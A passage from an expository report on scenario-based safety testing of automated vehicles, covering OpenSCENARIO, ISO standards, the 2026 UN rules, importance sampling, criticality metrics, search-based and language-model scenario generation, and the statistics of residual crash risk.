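But the 325-metre case is impossible only under an assumption missing from the listing. A car that never exceeds 40 km/h can cover at most 267 metres in 24 seconds. A car that accelerates at 2 m/s² to about 61 km/h, holds that speed and then brakes at the same rate to 40 km/h covers the full 325 metres. Whether a combination is possible depends on how the car is allowed to drive between the two end points, and an attribute-level description does not specify this. A tool that assumed constant acceleration would discard cases that a real driver could produce.

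Menzel and colleagues had covered such dependencies with conditions like the one that kept the car behind the truck. Neurohr and colleagues report that practitioners did not adopt this part of the definition and that it never became part of the XML standard. In DSL, an author who thinks of such a condition can write it as a constraint.

### How software turns constraints into a run

Constraints make a description shorter but harder to execute. A computer can generate thousands of concrete scenarios from a logical one in seconds by picking values from the ranges. For an abstract scenario, it has to search for a course of events that satisfies every condition. Neurohr and colleagues note that for some logics, no procedure can always decide whether such a course of events exists. The DSL standard leaves the search method to tool makers.

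*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes one open-source method, with an overtaking manoeuvre as the example. The DSL code requires one car to start 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane, move to the lane on the left, pass it, and return to the original lane 5 to 10 metres in front.

1. The program converts the code into a chain of phases, with a condition for moving from each phase to the next.
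2. It rewrites the chain as a logic problem and adds some simple physics, so that the cars cannot jump from place to place.
3. A solver finds a rough plan, a sequence of positions and lanes that meets every condition.
4. A motion planner, of the kind that steers automated vehicles, turns the plan into paths that a car could drive.
5. A monitor compares the finished run with the original conditions, and the program keeps only the runs that comply.

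Bartocci and colleagues report compliant simulations within minutes. However, their program assumes that all vehicles start from a standstill, which the overtaking code does not require. Each run correctly refines the scenario, but all the runs come from one part of its legal space. A tester who saw only that the runs complied with the code could miss this.

The fifth step can also be used on its own to decide whether a recorded drive contains an overtaking manoeuvre. Neurohr and colleagues consider abstract scenarios suitable for this, but not logical ones, because a logical scenario identifies a drive mainly by its starting conditions rather than by what happens later.

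### Where people still have to judge

No program can use the subset test to check the step from words to formal text, because a sentence has no exact legal space. ASAM says that this conversion often depends on the user's experience or interpretation. Its example is a test plan that calls for an "aggressive" cut-in. One engineer might define that as a gap below 5 metres and another as a time to collision below two seconds. Both definitions follow the plan, but if the two cars are travelling at the same speed, a cut-in with a gap of 4 metres is aggressive only by the first.

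ASAM's own chapter shows how easily a scenario's code and its explanation can disagree. The code for its emergency-vehicle scenario requires at least two lanes, but the explanation below describes a location with "more than two lanes". An engineer who relied on the explanation would leave out every two-lane road. The code also sets the side of the cut-in to "right", while the explanation describes a cut-in from the left. These are consistent only if "right" means the direction the vehicle moves rather than the side it comes from. The intended meaning cannot be determined from the code because, according to a comment in it, users would have to define the cut-in manoeuvre themselves.

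Formal text can also contain mistakes that a program accepts. Gamage and Gamage built a compiler that translates DSL into behaviour for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and report a successful demonstration in which a truck cuts in and brakes. As printed, one line of the demonstration's code defines a speed as the product of two speeds, which is not a speed. The two were presumably meant to be added.

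Moving from abstract to logical scenarios takes more judgement. ASAM states that no finite set of logical scenarios can replace an abstract one, because a map offers endless locations and speeds. That reason is not quite enough, since a single parameter range already contains infinitely many speeds. A better reason is that an abstract scenario can leave the number of decisions open. If a driver can either brake or not brake each second, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible courses over ten seconds. An abstract scenario can cover them all with one constraint, while a logical scenario needs a separate parameter for each second. If the duration is open too, no fixed list of parameters is long enough.

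Neurohr and colleagues offer a proof that some abstract scenarios have no logical equivalent. They construct a scenario that branches in two at every instant of continuous time and show that it has more possible courses than there are real numbers, whereas a finite set of ranges can describe only as many courses as there are real numbers. Their count seems to include courses that switch back and forth at every instant, which their definition of a concrete scenario excludes. They say that the difference is theoretical and that the two levels are probably equally expressive in practice. For testers, this means somebody has to choose which logical scenarios to write, and the abstract scenario does not contain a rule for choosing.

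Engineers also work upward, from a concrete scenario to a more abstract one. After a collision on the road, they may have the exact paths of two cars and want more tests of the same kind. ASAM advises them to work out which relations made the case special and write those relations as constraints. The resulting tests depend on what the engineers decide caused the collision. If it was the short gap, they will keep the gap and vary the weather, and if it was the wet road, they will keep the road wet and vary the gap.

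### What the ISO standards add

Engineers can write scenarios in OpenSCENARIO, but they also need to know when to use them and what to do with the results. Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover this. ISO 34502 describes a safety evaluation process for developers to follow while designing the vehicle. According to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, it applies to automated driving on limited-access highways, the same kind of road that PEGASUS studied.

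ISO 34505, published in 2025, covers how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases. According to BSI, a test case must contain an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, the platform on which it runs, and the expected result. The standard also describes how to rate test cases by how often a situation occurs and how critical and complex it is, and how to assess the coverage of requirements and operating conditions. It applies to systems at Level 3 and above.

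ISO 34502 explicitly excludes safety problems that involve misuse, the interface between people and the vehicle, or cybersecurity. In vehicle safety, misuse usually means that a driver uses a system in a way its makers did not intend, such as sleeping at the wheel of a car that still needs supervision. Breaking into the car's software to cause a crash would fall under cybersecurity. The exclusion may be reasonable, since other standards deal with these subjects, but it means that the evaluation process was designed for hazards that nobody causes deliberately, and that the closest counterpart to an AI threat model is outside the standard's scope.

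### Scenarios in the UN rules of 2026

Governments had to decide whether to prescribe scenarios by law. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. It voted twice on identical texts because countries belong to two different treaties. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

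Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said they would take effect in roughly one month. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, said the secretary of the responsible UN working party expected this to happen in January 2027. The January 2027 date is more credible because it comes from a named official.

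The rules require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor their vehicles after launch. Manufacturers must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The rules rely more on safety management and the safety case than on strict pass/fail tests, and they contain no fixed list of scenarios that every vehicle must pass. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes an accompanying guide that covers normal, critical and failure situations.

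This leaves much of the choice of scenarios to the manufacturer. In April 2026, officials discussed proposals for how an assessor could check that choice. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the European Commission proposed an explanation of the confirmatory tests, which assessors use to check the manufacturer's claims. The scenarios for these tests would depend on the vehicle's function, its operational design domain and the safety case. The engineering association SAE proposed that assessors could identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them, as well as variations of tests already done, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That would make it harder for a manufacturer to pass by tuning the vehicle to scenarios it chose.

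The Commission also proposed revised wording on tests of the fall-back response, the vehicle's reaction when it can no longer drive normally. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the guide would encourage manufacturers to explain why they chose their scenarios and how they settled on the number. The revised text no longer mentions statistical methods for setting the sample size, so each manufacturer would have to make its own case for how much coverage is enough.

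A proposed UN task force would help manufacturers and authorities share information about scenarios. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ESRI*, the task force's terms of reference bar it from proposing scenarios for regulations, a regulatory catalogue, or requirements for how regulations use scenarios.

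## Simulation studies on choosing concrete scenarios by frequency and criticality

A manufacturer that chooses its own scenarios, as the UN rules of 2026 allow, must also decide which values to run within each logical scenario. For a motorway cut-in, the two parameters might be the gap when the other car enters the lane (say, 5 to 50 metres) and the closing speed (say, 0 to 15 metres per second). A tester with a simulator can spread the runs over these ranges, sample values in proportion to how often they occur in real traffic, or concentrate on the cases most likely to end in a crash.

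### Spreading runs over the ranges

The simplest method is to sample each range at equal steps. Steps of 5 metres and 3 metres per second give ten gaps and six closing speeds, or 60 runs. Halving both steps raises the number to 209, and every further parameter multiplies it, which is how the PEGASUS traffic-jam example reached nearly 9.8 million combinations. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* notes that a fine grid produces many redundant tests, yet any grid leaves untested values between its points, where a safety violation can go unnoticed.

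Testers can reduce the number of runs by grouping values that should produce the same behaviour into equivalence classes and testing one value from each. Suppose the vehicle's specification calls for emergency braking when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away, gentle braking up to 4 seconds, and no reaction beyond that. Three runs would cover the three behaviours. Boundary-value analysis adds runs just on either side of 1.5 and 4 seconds, which would reveal programming errors such as writing "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". Both techniques depend on knowing where the behaviour changes. If part of the vehicle's software has learned from data, the real boundary may differ from the one in the specification.

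Menzel and colleagues also list combinatorial methods, of which pairwise testing is the best known. It requires every pair of values to occur together in at least one test. With three parameters of two values each, there are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair:

| Test | Gap | Road | Closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Dry | High |
| 2 | Short | Wet | Low |
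| 3 | Long | Dry | Low |
| 4 | Long | Wet | High |

The saving grows quickly. Ten parameters with five values each need at least 25 tests, because any two of them have 25 pairs of values. A good program will find a set of a few dozen. However, no test in the table combines a short gap, a wet road and a high closing speed, which is the case most likely to end in a crash. A tester who suspects that failures need three conditions at once has to cover every combination of three values, which for the parameters in the table means running all eight tests.

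None of these methods accounts for how often a combination occurs on the road. If six of the 60 grid runs ended in a crash, that would not mean that one in ten real cut-ins end in a crash.

### Drawing runs from real traffic

To estimate how often a vehicle would crash, a tester can draw each run's values from the operational distribution, for example one built from traffic recordings as in PEGASUS. Frequent combinations then come up frequently, and the share of runs that end in a crash is an estimate of the crash probability per cut-in. The drawback is the number of runs. If the true probability is γ and the tester makes n runs, the standard error relative to γ is

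$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{n\,\gamma}}$$

Estimating a crash probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million simulation runs. About 100 of those runs would end in a crash, and the precision depends almost entirely on that count. The other 999,900 or so use computing time but add very little precision.

Importance sampling draws the dangerous cases more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. Let f(x) be the probability density of a case x in real traffic and f*(x) its density in the test programme. With I(x) equal to 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

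$$\hat{\gamma}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{f^{*}(x_i)}$$

Suppose that 1% of real cut-ins have a gap below 10 metres, that 1% of these end in a crash, and that no others do. The crash probability is again 1 in 10,000. If the tester draws short gaps in half of the runs, each crash has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. In 1,000 runs, about 500 would have a short gap and about five would crash, so the estimate is 5 × 0.02/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. A relative standard error of 10% now takes about 20,000 runs, a fiftieth of the original number.

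The correction works only if the tester's distribution includes every case that could end in a crash. A tester who never drew gaps above 10 metres would miss any crashes at those gaps, and weighting the other results could not correct for the omission. In theory, the best distribution contains only the crashes, in their natural proportions. A single run would then give γ exactly, but the tester would already have to know γ to construct that distribution.

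### An experiment with recorded cut-ins

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, tried importance sampling on data from Ann Arbor, Michigan. Cars with cameras had recorded 403,581 lane changes by other drivers. In about 174,000 of them, the recording car was closing on the car that moved in front. The researchers modelled these cut-ins with three quantities: the other car's speed, the gap and the time to collision. They tested a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and an emergency brake based on that of a 2011 Volvo V60.

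A program searched for a good test distribution over ten rounds. In each round, it simulated 100 cut-ins and shifted the distribution towards those that had ended badly. The researchers estimated the rates of crashes, moderate to fatal injuries, and "conflicts", in which the tested car came within about 9 metres of the other car's rear bumper. They stopped when the estimate was within 20% at 80% confidence.

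| Event | Ordinary driving needed | Simulated driving needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 |

Importance sampling accounts for only part of these ratios. For conflicts, it cut the number of simulated cut-ins from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 arises because the simulation left out the 7.64 miles that a driver in the recordings covered between one such cut-in and the next. Any simulation of isolated cut-ins would have that advantage. The count of 364 also seems to exclude the runs used to search for the sampling distribution, which at 100 runs a round would add at least 1,000. Crashes are much rarer than conflicts, and Zhao and colleagues note that importance sampling generally helps more with rarer events.

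The best distribution depended on the event. For conflicts, the program drew shorter gaps and left the time to collision almost unchanged. For crashes, it did the opposite, because the simulated emergency brake reacts to the time to collision. A distribution tuned to one vehicle may therefore work poorly for another. The estimate would still be correct on average, but it could need many more runs to converge.

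The accelerated runs and the plain random runs converged on the same conflict rate, which confirms that the weighting works. But both used the same traffic model, so their agreement cannot show whether that model describes Ann Arbor correctly.

### Measuring how critical a case is

Crashes are too rare to guide a search, so testers need a metric that also distinguishes near misses from uneventful runs. The most common criticality metric is the time to collision, which also appears in the PEGASUS database. For example, a 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives a time to collision of 2 seconds. A tester can call a run critical if its lowest time to collision falls below a threshold.

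The critical part of a logical scenario is the set of concrete scenarios that cross the threshold. In the two-parameter cut-in, with a threshold of 2 seconds at the moment the other car enters the lane, these are the cases in which the gap in metres is at most twice the closing speed in metres per second. They fill 23% of the parameter space, or 15% if the threshold is lowered to 1.5 seconds. Neither figure measures how often such cut-ins happen, and both describe the situation before the tested vehicle reacts. If the tester instead uses the lowest value during the run, the critical part also depends on the vehicle, because one that brakes early keeps more cases above the threshold.

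A metric can also miss danger altogether. The earlier cut-in with a 4-metre gap and equal speeds has an infinite time to collision, although the car behind could not stop in time if the one in front braked hard. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* therefore calls for using several metrics together, with evidence that each one reflects real danger. Thresholds need evidence too, and the paper cites a proposal to fit them to hand-labelled scenarios. Even a perfect metric can only measure what the parameters describe and the simulator calculates. For example, if the position of the sun is not a parameter, a search cannot reveal that the vehicle fails when the sun is low.

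### A threshold written into law

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires that an active automated lane-keeping system not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex on critical traffic situations uses a careful human driver as the benchmark for what is preventable. These systems control steering and speed on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version of the regulation, in force since January 2021 according to the United Nations treaty record, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the January 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

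For cut-ins, the regulation makes this precise. Lexploria, a legal research site, reproduces two of the conditions: the other car keeps a constant speed lower than the tested vehicle's, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The vehicle must then avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured as the other car's tyre enters the lane, meets this condition:

$$TTC>\frac{v_{rel}}{2\times 6\ \text{m/s}^2}+0.35\ \text{s}$$

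Here v_rel is the closing speed. The formula corresponds to a vehicle that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². By the time it matches the other car's speed, it has closed the gap by 0.35 × v_rel + v_rel²/12 metres. Dividing that by v_rel gives the right-hand side.

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The vehicle must therefore handle the 20-metre cut-in, which leaves 2 seconds. A 10-metre cut-in leaves 1 second and falls outside the formula, but a vehicle with the same 0.35-second delay could still avoid the collision by braking at 7.7 m/s². Zhao and colleagues assumed that their emergency brake could reach 10 m/s² on a road with good grip. The regulation also has a general rule that a system must avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. A vehicle that failed at 10 metres might therefore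 satisfy the formula but break the general rule.

The legal threshold separates collisions that a vehicle should avoid from those it cannot be expected to avoid. A program that searched only for the lowest time to collision would tend to select cut-ins as unavoidable as the obstacle 12 metres ahead. Cases near the threshold are more useful because good and poor systems produce different results there.

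### Searching for the most critical cases

A search program runs some concrete scenarios, keeps the most critical, changes their values slightly and runs the new versions. A genetic algorithm, a common type, also combines parts of two of the scenarios it kept. Such programs can find many collisions in few runs, but the collisions may all have the same cause.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LeGEND*, measured this effect on Apollo, the driving software made by the Chinese company Baidu. They ran 1,400 simulations with each of three methods and sorted the resulting collisions by the manoeuvres that led to them. Random generation produced 64 collisions of two types. AV-Fuzzer, a genetic search for critical cases, produced 297 collisions but only of four types. Their own system, LeGEND, also uses a genetic search, but starts from many different functional scenarios taken from accident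 reports. It produced 96 collisions of 11 types, including every type the other two methods found.

A developer who wants to repair Apollo would learn more from the 96 collisions than from the 297. However, the setup of the comparison favours LeGEND. AV-Fuzzer cannot easily change the road or the number of vehicles, so Tang and colleagues ran it with both fixed, which may have prevented it from producing some of the 11 types.

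*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* had described the underlying problem four years earlier. The critical part of a logical scenario can consist of several separate regions. One region might contain short gaps with high closing speeds, and another long gaps at which the camera mistakes a white lorry for the sky. A search that improves its cases step by step will reach one of these regions and stay there, because every path to the other leads through harmless cases. The paper suggests repeating the search with different starting points and step lengths. If several searches end in the same place, that is some evidence that no other region exists, but not proof.

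Some programs change the behaviour of the surrounding traffic instead of its starting values. Feng and colleagues presented one such method, dense reinforcement learning, in *Nature* in 2023. The surrounding vehicles learn to create dangerous situations, and the training concentrates on safety-critical moments because most driving contains nothing to learn from. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites this method as evidence that learning methods can actively expose failures.

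A program that makes another vehicle behave dangerously must first choose which vehicle to control. *LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making this choice in 485 recorded traffic scenes. A small language model wrote a rule for picking the attacking vehicle and revised it after each round of simulated attacks. The table shows the share of scenes that ended in a collision when there was one attacker. The replayed car follows the path a human driver took and cannot react, while the learned driver can.

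| How the attacker was chosen | Replayed car | Learned driver |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 18% | 22% |
| Shortest time to collision | 54% | 38% |
| Rule written by the language model | 64% | 45% |

Time to collision was much better than chance but missed some of the most dangerous vehicles. In one scene, the tested car was turning left at a junction, and the metric picked a vehicle arriving from the right. The language model's rule picked the oncoming car, which caused a realistic collision. The comparison was uneven because the model could improve its rule over several rounds while the metric stayed fixed. But it illustrates why testers need to check a metric before relying on it to select cases.

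### Language models as scenario writers

LeGEND also uses a language model to work through the levels of the scenario hierarchy. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 twenty American accident reports. The model first reduced each report to a short sequence of manoeuvres, then turned that sequence into a logical scenario for the genetic search. When the researchers skipped the sequence and asked for the logical scenario directly, the same number of simulations produced 28 collisions of only two types.

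The model's main weakness was the parameter ranges. Of the nine causes of failure the researchers examined in the direct version, four were ranges that did not fit the accident. Ten graduate students who checked the full version on five reports also rated the ranges as less accurate than the roads and manoeuvres. This may be because the reports describe what happened without giving every distance and speed. The model has to make up the missing numbers, whereas PEGASUS took them from recordings.

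Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing*, found examples of language models generating scenarios at every level of abstraction. Language models have turned accident videos into functional scenarios, traffic rules into abstract ones and accident reports into logical ones, and some write executable OpenSCENARIO files directly. At the chip company Qualcomm, a model helped engineers identify 20% more hazardous scenarios for an emergency brake than they had found by hand. In several of the surveyed studies, experts still had to correct the models' hazard analyses. Others used a language model to assess whether generated scenarios were realistic, which would be weak evidence if that model made the same errors about traffic as the one that generated them.

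A more recent experiment used an indoor robot instead of a car. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, had a language model on a laptop arrange obstacles and targets for a simulated robot. A second model criticised each layout, and the first then used the simulation results to plan further ones. They compared 512 of these layouts with 512 from each of two random generators and ran every layout 50 times. The robot completed fewer runs in the language model's layouts, and its worst scores were lower, but its typical scores were higher. The model therefore seems to have produced many easy layouts and a few very hard ones.

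The robot had learned to navigate in millions of random layouts, so random tests resembled its training more closely than the language model's tests did, which may explain part of the difference. Hodge and colleagues also found that the language model kept to the permitted ranges only when its instructions contained them. Without the description of the environment, it placed obstacles at four times the standard size when the limit was three, so the resulting scenario was no longer a refinement of the one the researchers had specified.

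### When similar cases have different outcomes

Many of these methods assume that a small change in the parameters causes only a small change in the outcome. Equivalence classes depend on this smoothness, and so does a step-by-step search, which compares nearby cases to find the more dangerous direction.

The smoothness assumption is reasonable for braking distances but much less safe for perception, because vehicles recognise objects with machine-learning models. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* points out that such models can misclassify an object after a small change in the input, so testers who assume smoothness need to provide evidence for it. A vehicle might brake for a grey car at 20 metres and at 25 metres but fail to recognise it at 22 metres, where a reflection falls across the rear window.

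This problem may not appear in simulation. Zhao, Lam and colleagues tested a simulated car made up of control equations that used the exact gap and speed. It had no camera that could misread a reflection, so its behaviour changed gradually wherever the equations did. A grid or search that works well on such a model may work badly on a complete vehicle.

Random sampling does not need smoothness, because the tester only counts crashes. The estimate is valid even if crashes are scattered irregularly over the parameter space. Importance sampling is also valid in that case, provided its distribution includes all the places where crashes can occur. But when crashes are scattered, a program can't easily learn where to draw more cases, so much of the saving in simulation runs disappears.

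### Frequent cases or critical cases

Engineers disagree about whether tests should follow the frequencies of real traffic or concentrate on dangerous situations. The best argument for following frequencies is that the risk to people on the road depends on the crash rate, which a test that ignores frequencies cannot estimate. Zhao, Lam and colleagues object to worst-case testing for this reason. For example, one vehicle might fail in a situation that occurs once in a billion cut-ins, while another handles that situation but crashes in one of every 100,000 ordinary cut-ins. A worst-case test would rank the second vehicle higher, although it would injure far more people. The researchers also object to fixed lists of tests, because a manufacturer can tune a vehicle to the list.

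One argument for choosing critical scenarios is that developers need to find faults. A million random runs may produce 100 crashes, and a developer who has seen ten of them may already know what to repair. Choosing scenarios by frequency also assumes that a scenario's probability corresponds to its importance for the safety argument. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* questions this assumption, because unlikely combinations can be critical and selecting by frequency may remove them before testing.

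Training on rare, critical cases can also improve driving in ordinary traffic. Mei and colleagues trained one driving program on recorded scenes alone and another on the same scenes plus versions with two attackers. In 100 unaltered scenes not used in training, the first program crashed in 22.6% and the second in 8.8%. The first program was far from ready for the road, so the gain may be smaller for a mature system.

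Importance sampling partly reconciles the two positions because it concentrates on dangerous cases and still produces a rate. But each weight depends on how often a dangerous case occurs in real traffic, and recordings supply that frequency least reliably. In the earlier example, if short gaps made up 2% of real cut-ins instead of 1%, the true crash rate would be twice the estimate, and further simulation would not reveal the error. Anyone stating a crash rate therefore has to justify these frequencies with data from outside the simulator. A developer looking for faults can manage without them and use the runs better by searching for critical cases.

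## What passed scenarios show about crash risk

A developer who has searched every logical scenario and repaired the faults can report how much of the scenario space the tests covered. Nobody can work out a crash rate from that figure, which depends partly on how the testers divide the parameter ranges. In the cut-in example, the same 60 runs of the same vehicle cover every point of the coarser grid but only 29% of the 209 points in the grid with half the step size.

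The share of failed tests is not a crash rate either. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) tested eight openly available driving programs in simulation, and one of them, Autoware, drove unsafely in 61% of the cases at intersections with yield signs. *TeraSim* (2025), which placed Autoware in simulated everyday traffic, reports about one crash every 240 miles. That is some 2,000 times the human rate, but still far less frequent than a failure at most intersections. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues chose cases close to the limit of what a car can do, which are uncommon in everyday traffic.

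### Weighting each class by how often it occurs

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a measure that connects test results to risk. It is the probability θ that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from real driving. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or any other event the assessor cares about. If n logical scenarios divide up the operational design domain, then

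$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\theta_i$$

where wᵢ is the share of real driving that belongs to logical scenario i, and θᵢ is the probability of failure within it. If cut-ins made up 2% of all scenarios and the vehicle failed in one cut-in out of 1,000, cut-ins would contribute 0.00002 to the total. A coverage figure contains neither of these numbers.

An example from outside traffic shows how much the weights matter. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) imagines a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94% accuracy, while a colleague with the opposite mix measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers covered both classes and made no mistakes, but neither measured the accuracy the program would have in use.

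### What remains after testing and repair

Developers also test to find faults and repair them, so Zhao and colleagues ask how much risk is left afterwards. Their simplest case is a vehicle with a single fault, which causes failure with probability q in a randomly drawn scenario. If any test reveals the fault, the developer removes it completely and the risk falls to zero. Otherwise it stays at q. After t random tests, the expected risk is therefore

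$$E[\theta]=q\,(1-q)^t$$

Zhao and colleagues treat driving test miles as this kind of random testing, because traffic supplies scenarios in their natural proportions. In scenario-based testing, the developer instead runs tᵢ tests in each class i. If one such test reveals the fault with probability dᵢ, the expected risk is

$$E[\theta]=q\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-d_i)^{t_i}$$

Suppose q is 0.001 and the developer can afford 1,000 tests. Random testing misses the fault with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and leaves an expected risk of about 0.00037. Now suppose the developer divides the tests equally among ten classes, and the fault lies entirely within one of them. The result depends on how much of real driving that class makes up:

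| Faulty class as a share of driving | Chance that one test in it fails | Chance that 100 tests miss the fault | Expected risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.003% | 0.00000003 |
| 10% | 1% | 37% | 0.00037 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 82% | 0.0008 |

A fault in a rare class is easy to find once someone tests that class, because it must cause failures there often to reach an overall probability of 0.001. Random testing would visit the class only about ten times. In a class that makes up half of driving, random testing runs about 500 tests and the equal division only 100, while the other 900 look for the fault where it cannot be. (In the paper, the sentence on this last case calls the risk after scenario-based testing lower than after random testing, but the formulas give the opposite.)

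The developer could instead divide the tests in proportion to real driving. The class with half of the driving would then get 500 tests, and the expected risk would fall to 0.00037, the same as for random testing. But the class with 1% of the driving would get only ten tests and leave a risk of 0.00035, so almost all the advantage of scenario-based testing would disappear.

A fault can also affect every class, as when a camera misreads reflections wherever they occur. The division into classes is then irrelevant, and scenario-based testing is better only if a chosen case is more likely than a random one to reveal the fault. If each chosen case had a 0.5% chance of revealing it, 1,000 tests would leave an expected risk of about 0.000007. If the chance were 0.05%, they would leave 0.0006, which is more than random testing would leave.

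These expected values average over test campaigns that found the fault and campaigns that missed it. If all 1,000 tests passed, the developer has repaired nothing and any fault remains, so a confidence bound is more useful. After 1,000 passes in randomly drawn scenarios, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that θ is below 0.3%. If the 1,000 passes are instead split into 100 in each of ten classes, one of which makes up half of driving, the failure probability within that class could still be almost 3%. Overall, θ could then be as high as 1.5%, five times the bound from random testing.

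### Why testers disagreed about partitions

The question is older than automated driving. In partition testing, software engineers divide a program's possible inputs into classes and test some from each. Hamlet and Taylor stated their conclusion about the method in the title of a 1990 paper, *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. Zhao and colleagues adapted their model from a 1998 paper by Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini, *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. That paper judged a test method by how reliable the software is after repair rather than by the number of faults found.

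Zhao and colleagues conclude from this literature that nobody has proved partition testing is generally better than random testing at finding faults, although engineers often assume it is. Random testing can do better under conditions that are not especially unusual. They also conclude that partition testing can still produce an estimate of risk if the tester knows how often each class occurs and how often each case occurs within its class.

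The number of faults is a poor measure of risk because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao and colleagues cite Adams's study of large IBM systems, which found that more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing 100 such faults would prevent about one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. A search for unusual critical cases may therefore lead to more repairs but improve safety less than a search for common ones.

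The assumption of perfect repair is harder to defend. Zhao and colleagues leave out partial repairs for simplicity, though they note that the original paper discusses them. Wiesbrock points out that nobody can locate the line of code that made a neural network mistake a cat for a dog. Developers can retrain the network with more pictures, but they cannot assume that this removes exactly one fault and adds none. The expected risks in the table are therefore best cases for a vehicle's perception, and the developer has to measure the failure rate again after each repair.

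### Checking the simulator against the road

Most scenario tests run in simulation, so they measure how often a simulated vehicle fails. Zhao and colleagues propose a test of whether that rate is close enough to the real one. They call it risk estimation fidelity. A simulator passes if

$$\Pr\left(\left|\hat{\theta}_s-\hat{\theta}_r\right|<\varepsilon\right)>1-\alpha$$

where the two estimates come from simulated and real scenarios, ε is the largest difference the assessor accepts, and 1 − α is the required confidence.

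In their example, a tester runs 500 scenarios on real roads and observes 17 near misses, or 3.4%. In 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios, the tester observes 45, or 2.25%. The tester wants 95% confidence that the rates differ by less than two percentage points. The measured difference is 1.15 points with a standard error of about 0.88, which gives only 83% confidence, so the simulator fails the test.

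The tester then runs 4,000 simulated scenarios, observes 102 near misses and reaches 91% confidence. Most of this gain comes from the higher near-miss rate in the new runs. At the old rate, doubling the number of runs would have raised the confidence only to 84%, because about 86% of the statistical uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios, and more driving would reduce that part but more simulation would not. Next, the tester improves the simulator and observes 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, which raises the confidence to just above 95%.

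The tester finally runs 50,000 scenarios in the approved simulator and estimates a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This interval applies only to the simulator. The rate measured on the road was 3.4%, and the approval allows for an error of two percentage points, so the interval is far too narrow for real driving.

The method is much weaker when failures are rare. Suppose the tester counts crashes, and neither the 500 road scenarios nor the 2,000 simulated ones contain any. Both crash rates are then zero, so even a simulator in which cars could not collide would pass. But 500 scenarios without a crash are compatible with a real crash rate of up to 0.6%. The tolerance of two percentage points is also too large, since it is 200 times a crash rate of 1 in 10,000.

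Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They regard a failed check as good evidence that the simulator is inaccurate or the road sample unusual, but say a pass has to be combined with evidence about the physical models and how carefully people built them. They also warn that two similar rates can come from quite different failures. In the version accepted for a 2025 conference, they wrote that the measure ensures that safety claims based on simulation are statistically defensible. In another version, they call it a first step, which fits the example better.

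### Looking for classes that nobody listed

The weighted sum is correct only if the list of classes is complete, because a missing class adds nothing to the estimated risk, however dangerous it is. The PEGASUS partners could not guarantee that their set of scenarios was complete, and further tests within the listed classes would not have revealed an omission.

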